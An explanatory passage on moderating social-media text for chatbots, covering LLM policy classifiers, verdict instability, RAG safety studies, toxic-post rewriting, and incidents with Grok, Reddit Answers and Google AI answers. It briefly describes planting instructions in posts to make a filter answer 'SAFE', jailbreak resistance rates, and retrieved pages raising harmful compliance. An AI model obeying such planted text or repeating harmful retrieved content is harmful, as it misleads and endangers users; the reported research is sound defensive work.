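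The most relevant test is in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 4,000 real posts with images from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, and labelled them by hand. They then gave general-purpose models Bluesky's own policy. The table shows results on 1,000 random posts, of which the researchers judged 2.7% unsafe.

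| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of the 27 unsafe posts and wrongly flagged about 15 of the other 973. Filtering a chatbot's pool of posts this way would remove hardly any good material and reduce the harmful share from 2.7% to about 0.9%. With only 27 unsafe posts, each one changes recall by nearly four percentage points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Several of Bluesky's categories concern nudity and graphic images, which may be easier to recognise than a veiled insult.

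Llama Guard did badly on the same posts, with an F1 of 0.14 compared with 0.44 for the general model on which Meta based it. It still scored lower than that model when given Bluesky's full policy. Training a model on one fixed set of categories seems to make it worse at applying others, so a builder can't assume that a guard model will follow whatever policy is pasted into it.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, set a much harder task. They wrote policies of increasing complexity for 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, and asked models to list every rule each conversation broke, usually about six. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the list was exactly right.

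| Kind of policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 separate rules | 54.0 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| About 29 rules, with exceptions and conditions | 35.3 | 2.0 | 42.3 |
| About 33 rules built on invented concepts | 12.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

A chatbot only has to detect whether a post breaks any rule, which is far easier. But the large drop in the second row is a reason to avoid policies full of exceptions. Most of the drop disappeared when the model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already collected next to it. For the family chatbot, that means three or four short requests per post instead of one long one.

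Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a statement that a chatbot had quoted or denied for the chatbot's own view. Older hate-speech detectors failed on the same kind of sentence, such as "My teacher said girls can't do physics, and she was wrong". Rule 1 of the family policy explicitly allows that post, but the exception helps only if the model correctly identifies who holds the view.

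### Vague rules and unstable verdicts

One objection to written policies is that they are still hard to word precisely. A rule such as "Reject anything inappropriate" leaves the decision to whatever the model learned in training, and two models may have learned different things. Majumdar and colleagues found that models given only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's categories flagged far more random posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%.

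Adding detail to a policy helps only up to a point, however. Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long and Meta's is about 26,000. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 to cite the rules behind its decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, it left half of the 177 available rules uncited. Some of those rules may not have applied to the posts, but a builder should check that a new rule changes some verdicts before relying on it.

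A more serious worry is that a model's verdicts may change even when the policy's meaning stays the same. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small models on XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking texts. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of them. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered the rate to 49%, and merely swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" lowered it to 33%. Qwen2.5 7B's rates varied much less, at 21%, 24% and 16%.

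*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested how rewording a policy affects newer models that judge records of AI agents' actions. Rewording that kept the policy's meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation from asking again. For most of the models, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy caused the most reversals. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one reversed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction, so the models were responding to the rules as well as to their phrasing. GPT-5.6, the largest model in the study, showed no extra reversals from rewording.

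Stronger models therefore reduce the problem. Testing each new wording on a few hundred labelled posts before using it, and not changing it afterwards, also helps. A chatbot can also check each post against two wordings of the policy and drop the post if either verdict is "violation", since it usually has other posts to choose from.

The model's stated reasoning can help people find bad rules, but it doesn't prove that the model followed the policy. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented policy language. A program can at least check that each cited rule exists.

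*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the written policy with past decisions. The system, designed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, compares each new post with a library of 40,000 labelled cases. It retrieves the 16 most similar cases, and each one that is similar enough votes for its label. Staff change the policy by relabelling cases. On posts about hostility between men and women, precision reached 86.8% and recall 90.1% in the best categories. If no case is similar enough, the system sends the post to a person. A chatbot can't wait for that person's decision, but it can drop the post and let the person label it later.

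Anyone who plants posts could also include instructions to the filter, such as telling it to answer "SAFE". OpenAI tested a similar trick in ordinary chat, where a user's message tried to make the model say something its standing instructions forbade. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller in 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the models they came from. A post containing such an instruction would sound odd when the chatbot repeated it, so the trick is less attractive here than against a chatbot that summarises posts.

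### Time and money

*LPG* (2026), which proposes a faster design, found that guard models that write out their reasoning ran more than ten times slower. Majumdar and colleagues' Gemma 4 set-up processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. At that rate, RubyStar's 26 tweets would take about half a minute, too long for a spoken conversation. Testing the best candidate first would usually cut this to a second or two, and text without images should be quicker.

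The commercial models cost between $17 and $63 for the 4,000 posts, or roughly half a cent to one and a half cents each. At that price, checking posts would be expensive for a service with millions of conversations a day, though not for a student project. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has no fee per post, but it needs an Nvidia H100, an expensive data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

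OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that need a slower, closer check. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of the total computing power in some of its product launches. The company sometimes runs this check in the background and intervenes afterwards. That can work for text on a screen, which a program can remove, but not for a reply that a smart speaker has already spoken.

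Delay hardly matters with a stored collection. A new rule needs no retraining, but every old post has to be checked again. At 49 posts a minute, checking Sounding Board's 24,000 amusing thoughts would take just over eight hours, so a builder could change a rule in the evening and have the collection ready the next morning. Ruuh's 10 million pairs would take about 140 days on the same equipment.

### People who watch the conversations

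Rules and models miss some harmful posts, so someone has to check what the chatbots say. During the Alexa Prize, Amazon scanned conversation transcripts and shut down chatbots that gave inappropriate replies until their teams had fixed them. According to Dastin's sources, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, occasionally ordered a shutdown himself.

A shutdown stops the harm quickly and gives students who want high ratings a strong reason to be careful, but it removes every good reply along with the bad one. It also depends on someone noticing the problem. Customers talked to the chatbots for more than 60,000 hours during the 2018 contest, and one person listening for 40 hours a week would need nearly 29 years to hear it all. Amazon therefore had to rely largely on automatic scans and complaints. These can miss a reply that reveals a stranger's illness, because scans find the problems their designers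 expected and few users complain about such a reply.

Transcripts are also a privacy risk. Dastin reports that in July 2018 Amazon discovered a hacker had compromised a digital key to one of the student chatbots, which could have unlocked transcripts of its conversations. Amazon disabled the chatbot and made the students rebuild it. Users' names had been removed from the transcripts, but people confide in chatbots, and what they say can identify them. Keeping transcripts for a short time and restricting who can read them would reduce the risk, but would make problems that develop slowly harder to trace.

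Rohit Prasad, then head scientist for Alexa, told Dastin that Amazon couldn't foresee every problem because what offends people changes over time. "We are mostly reacting at this stage," Prasad said. Reacting means at least one customer hears each new kind of bad reply before there is a rule against it. A model that reads a written policy could have made the repair faster, since staff could have written the rule that afternoon and applied it to every chatbot in the contest without waiting for each team to fix its own.

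## When a language model rewrites posts instead of repeating them

Most filters can only keep a post or drop it. A language model can also read several posts and write a new answer from them, a method developers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

In the standard procedure, described in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a search program finds the texts in a collection that best match the user's question. A second program combines an instruction, those texts and the question into one input, and the model writes a response to it. Developers like the method because it can reduce invented facts and lets a chatbot use information from after its training.

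RAG may also make replies safer. Developers train most current models to avoid abuse and refuse dangerous requests, so a model that reads ten posts about toothache ought to leave out the insults and keep the advice. A filter can't do this when both are in the same post.

### Quoting, summarising and rewriting

A model can do three things with a post. Suppose a user asks about a bad tooth, and the search returns this invented post: "Only idiots pay a dentist for that. I pulled mine with pliers and it healed in a week."

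If the model quotes the post, the user gets the insult and the bad advice, though the quotation marks show that somebody else wrote them. A summary of several posts might read "Most people recommend a dentist, though one pulled the tooth at home." Rewriting the post to remove toxicity changes the tone but keeps the meaning, so the result might be "There's no need to pay a dentist. I pulled mine with pliers and it healed in a week." This version is the most dangerous of the three because it is polite and appears to come from the chatbot.

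| Harm in the post | Quoting | Summarising | Rewriting to remove toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing and insults | Keeps them | Usually drops them | Drops them |
| Implicit hate | Keeps it | Drops it if the model recognises it | Keeps the claim in politer words |
| A false speaker ("I'm a nurse") | Avoids it by naming the source | Avoids it if the answer says "one person wrote" | Keeps it |
| Private facts | Keeps them, and may name the author | Drops them if the model leaves out individuals | Keeps them |
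| Dangerous advice | Keeps it | Can drop or correct it | Keeps it |

Summarising can remove the most material, because the model chooses what to leave out. But a model that summarises also reads more posts, so it is more likely to read a harmful one that it then has to leave out. If 5% of posts are harmful, a chatbot that picks one at random has a 5% chance of picking a harmful one, while a model that reads five has a 23% chance of reading at least one.

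### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, this began after a troll account with a Jewish surname called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok replied that people with such surnames kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism.

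Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a code update brought back a set of old instructions. They made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and remained active for 16 hours. By testing the instructions, xAI traced the behaviour to three of them:

- Grok should be blunt and not fear offending "people who are politically correct".
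- It should understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep things engaging, and not repeat what the post already said.

The last two instructions would look harmless in any social chatbot's prompt, and a builder who wanted lively small talk might well write similar ones. But according to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to match earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Reddit users do much the same when they agree with offensive comments, but Grok's safety training should have prevented it.

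xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new standing instructions. Musk had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which puts more of the blame on the users who provoked it.

The code update may not have been the whole cause. Czopek reports that over the July 4 weekend, days before the update, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which is hard to explain as imitation of a thread. And in May 2025, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the instructions. Evidently, Grok could produce extremist replies without extremist posts to imitate.

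The timing supports xAI's account. The sixteen hours after the update ended at 6 p.m. Eastern time on July 8, around when Grok began disowning its earlier posts. The weekend's change and the old instructions may both have contributed. Either way, a few sentences of instructions were enough to overcome the model's training.

Users could still influence what Grok posted after the fix. In August 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* reported that people had got it to post offensive messages by putting text in their own X profiles. A filter that checks only posts would miss that text, and a model can pick up harmful text from anything in its input.

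### Reddit Answers and heroin

Reddit Answers composes replies from Reddit's own posts. In October 2025, the Reddit app offered "Related Answers" to a moderator reading a thread on r/FamilyMedicine, a forum about medical practice. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reports that one answer, about managing pain without opioids, suggested kratom, a herbal extract. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that kratom can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction.

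Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* adds that the tool suggested stopping prescribed medicines and taking high doses of kratom. When the moderator then asked it other medical questions, it suggested heroin for chronic pain and gave a mix of correct and potentially dangerous steps for fever in newborns.

A Reddit user who praises heroin may be honestly describing their own pain. The same account looks like a recommendation when it appears in an answer titled like a medical leaflet. It may contain nothing rude, so a model that has learned to avoid abusive language may still include it.

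Moderators of health forums complained that they could neither switch the feature off nor flag a bad answer. This left users less protected, because moderators could delete a dangerous comment from their forum but had no control over an answer that Reddit placed beside it.

Reddit responded by removing "Related Answers" on sensitive topics from conversation pages. It said the tool already excluded private, quarantined and adult communities, and some mature topics. Engadget asked which topics the new rule covered and had received no reply when it published. The change keeps bad answers away from people who didn't ask for them, but the announced change concerned only where answers appear, and the heroin suggestion came in reply to a direct question. Reddit announced no controls for moderators.

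### Search engines that quote forums

In May 2026, Google moved partly from summarising posts towards quoting them. According to Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice*, Google's AI answers can include a section of quotations from forums, blogs and social media, each with a link. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026) reports that the section shows each writer's name, handle or community, and that its title varies with the question and can be, for example, "Community Perspectives" or "Expert Advice".

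Naming the source solves the problem of the false speaker, since nobody will think that Google itself visited the hotel. It also openly leads strangers to the author, though they could already find the author by searching for the quoted words. The title "Expert Advice" creates a new problem. MediaPost's *Google AI Search Scours Social For 'Experts'* found it unclear how Google decides who is an expert. A post about pulling a tooth with pliers could fairly appear under "Community Perspectives", but calling it "Expert Advice" could lead someone to try it and get hurt.

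Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in the summaries lacked support in the cited source. If these errors were spread randomly, an answer with five claims would have a 45% chance of containing at least one. They probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower that figure, and an unsupported claim may still be true. But readers can't assume that a forum post cited in a summary supports what the summary says.

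Summaries can also be demeaning without containing rude words. In August 2026, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, searched Google for "I'm alone with an African". The AI answer advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. The search mentioned nothing about the other person except their origin, so the advice implied that Africans are a threat.

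Tangermann and Christian do not trace the answer to any forum post, and the phrase "I'm alone with" may have triggered standard safety advice. If so, the case raises concerns about safety training as well as sources. A month later, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) reported another kind of harm, from text that is usually well spelled and civil. Planted posts can also influence summaries, and 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which very short posts were often enough.

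### Safe documents, unsafe answers

These cases show that models sometimes pass on harmful material. Controlled experiments have tested whether giving a model retrieved text makes it behave worse in general.

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, classified each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers counted a paragraph as unsafe only if two models agreed, and a set of five as unsafe if it contained at least one such paragraph. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from five of the models.

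| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Unsafe documents had the larger effect when present, but they appeared in only 5.3% of the sets. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the rest, so its overall rate was 0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5, or about 9.2%. Sets with only safe documents accounted for roughly 7.5 of those 9.2 points, so even a perfect document filter would have left most of the unsafe responses in place.

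The researchers read a sample of the unsafe responses the model gave when its source documents were safe. Sometimes the model used harmless information for harmful purposes, such as drawing on a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers direct questions and that instructions to summarise sources fall outside that training.

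Gemma's low figures are misleading. It also refused 22.2% of harmless questions that Wikipedia could answer, so it looked safe partly because it was bad at using documents.

A later experiment confirms the danger of harmful documents but casts doubt on the danger of safe ones. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of letting a search program choose them. They gave five openly available models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Because the questions are harmful, lower is better.

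| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi 4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

When the documents they were given contained the answer, all five models repeated it far more often. Documents on the same topic without the answer made little difference or even helped. A correct answer isn't always harmful, so three guard models also judged the responses. By majority vote, documents on the same topic clearly raised the rate of harmful responses only for Qwen, and raised it slightly for Phi.

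The last column is less reassuring than it looks, since models given unrelated documents often declined because they couldn't find the information, not because the request was dangerous. A user who asks about suicide and is told that the documents only cover gardening avoids harmful advice but still gets no help.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight open models with real web pages, which are closer to social media than Wikipedia is. The models received harmful requests along with a page to fetch, and another model scored their responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.66 with a relevant one. Even pages that argued against the request, such as safety warnings, raised the average to 2.25. Pages on unrelated subjects did not raise it.

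Nawal and colleagues think that a relevant page prompts the model to produce harmful information it already contains. As evidence, they found that harmful details in the responses were often not on the page. When they hid the page's subject-specific words but kept its disapproving tone, the model went back to refusing.

That finding is evidence against summarising posts before the model answers from them as a way to make RAG safer. With summaries in place of full pages, the score was still 0.58 points higher than without a page, because a good summary keeps the subject. It helped somewhat to have the model fetch the page first and receive the request in a later turn, which lowered the average from 2.66 to 2.44.

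Stronger models' scores changed much less. Pages arguing against the request raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, although they raised those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. None of the three studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

In all three, moreover, the user asked for something harmful. Most chatbot users don't, and the danger for them is that an innocent question brings up a harmful post. One of Nawal and colleagues' side experiments tested something close to this. When they gave Llama Guard the request and the page together, it stopped 86.1% of the harmful pairs. When they paired the same pages with a neutral request for a summary, it stopped only 35.0%. Some of those pages were warnings that it was right to let through, but even when given the pages alone, it flagged only 39.4% of those that directly enabled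 harm. The guard model had reacted mainly to the request, which doesn't help when the request is innocent and the post is harmful.

### Rewriting a toxic post

Rewriting is a narrower task than answering a question. The program has to turn one toxic sentence into an inoffensive one with the same meaning. This resembles translation, but translation programs learn from pairs of sentences in two languages, and in 2018 there was no collection of offensive sentences paired with polite equivalents.

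In *Fighting offensive language on social media with unsupervised text style transfer*, dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi (2018) of IBM describe a system that rewrites offensive sentences as inoffensive ones. They first used a classifier to sort about 10 million posts from Twitter and Reddit into offensive and inoffensive ones. One neural network then turned an offensive sentence into a list of numbers, a second wrote a new sentence from that list, and a third checked whether the result was still offensive. The system also converted the new sentence back into an offensive one and compared it with the original. Without this comparison, the system could have replaced every offensive sentence with an unrelated one, such as "Nice weather today", and still scored well.

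The system beat an earlier one on two of three measures, but it sometimes produced odd sentences. Dos Santos and colleagues suggested using improved versions to stop chatbots from repeating abuse. They acknowledged that their method worked when changing or removing a few words solved the problem, but would fail when a post used ordinary words offensively.

Researchers usually score a rewrite on whether it is inoffensive, keeps the original meaning and reads naturally. Dale (2021), in *Filtering and paraphrasing toxic utterances in dialogue systems*, reports human ratings of three later systems. The joint score combines the scores for inoffensiveness, meaning and naturalness.

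| Share of rewrites rated | Mask&Infill | CondBERT | ParaGeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive | 75% | 91% | 93% |
| Natural | 62% | 86% | 91% |
| Faithful to the meaning | 59% | 64% | 65% |
| Joint score | 27% | 50% | 55% |

All three methods were weakest on meaning. ParaGeDi writes a new paraphrase while favouring words more typical of safe text, CondBERT replaces only the toxic words, and a still simpler method deletes them. Deleting the swear word from one of Dale's Russian examples still leaves a parent threatening to kill a daughter with a stick if she ever dresses a certain way.

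Dale concluded that filtering worked better than rewriting for chatbots, at least at the time. Language models have improved a lot since, but a retrieval chatbot can usually pick another candidate reply instead of rewriting a rude one. Dale also points out that relevance matters more in casual conversation than preserving the meaning of a particular sentence. Rewriting is more useful on an obscure subject, such as how to unjam a certain printer, when the only post with the answer also contains insults.

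Developers no longer need to build a special system to rewrite toxic posts. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to rewrite a toxic text, then check that the content is preserved, and finally check that the toxicity is gone. The researchers chose that model partly because the larger GPT-4o refused to process the material more often.

A low toxicity score shows that a rewritten post sounds inoffensive, but the post can still be demeaning. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) started from up to 20,000 ToxiGen statements, and in the largest test only 0.01% of the resulting texts counted as toxic. However, nearly all ToxiGen statements lack slurs and swear words, so many demeaning ones already sounded inoffensive before they were rewritten.

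### A polite version of a hateful claim

A program might rewrite the invented post "Bloody refugees, thieving scum the lot of them" as "Refugees tend to steal." The new sentence contains no abusive words, reads naturally and keeps the meaning, so it would do well on all three measures. But it is still hateful because, like the original, it demeans refugees by calling them thieves.

A better model cannot solve this within the rules of the task. If the hateful claim is what the post means, removing it changes the meaning, which the rules forbid. Dale notes in passing that the task makes sense only if a text has some non-toxic meaning. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), the organisers of a 2025 competition in 15 languages avoided the problem by excluding sarcasm, coded hate and passive-aggressive remarks, so good results there are not evidence of how well models handle implicit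 hate.

A language model can remove toxic words from a post but leave its tone toxic. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) includes Chinese posts that use emoji to convey abuse. The model Qwen-Max scored 92% for removing toxic words from these posts, but 53% of its rewrites still had a toxic tone.

Rewriting can even make a post more demeaning. *Text Detoxification* (2025) gives a model several examples to imitate. One takes a harsh sentence accusing the Catholic Church of welcoming unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people and rewrites it as "The church is full of unrighteous people". The original criticizes how an institution treats people, which somebody could dispute. The rewrite insults the church's members instead, and a model that learns from the example may do the same to other posts.

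A polite version may also do more damage than the rude one. Most users would recognise "thieving scum" as abuse and discount it, but "Refugees tend to steal" sounds like information, especially from a chatbot. The polite version is also harder for a later filter to catch. Detectors missed more of the hateful posts in *SoftHateBench* when the wording was calm, and a program that removes toxicity makes the wording calmer.

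A builder should therefore judge what a post claims before letting a model change how it sounds. The printer post makes an acceptable claim apart from its name-calling, but the post about refugees doesn't. *LLM in the Loop* reports that GPT-4o mini declined to rewrite some texts, and the researchers removed those from their collection because they might be meaningless or beyond repair. A chatbot can also discard any post the model declines to rewrite and try the next candidate.
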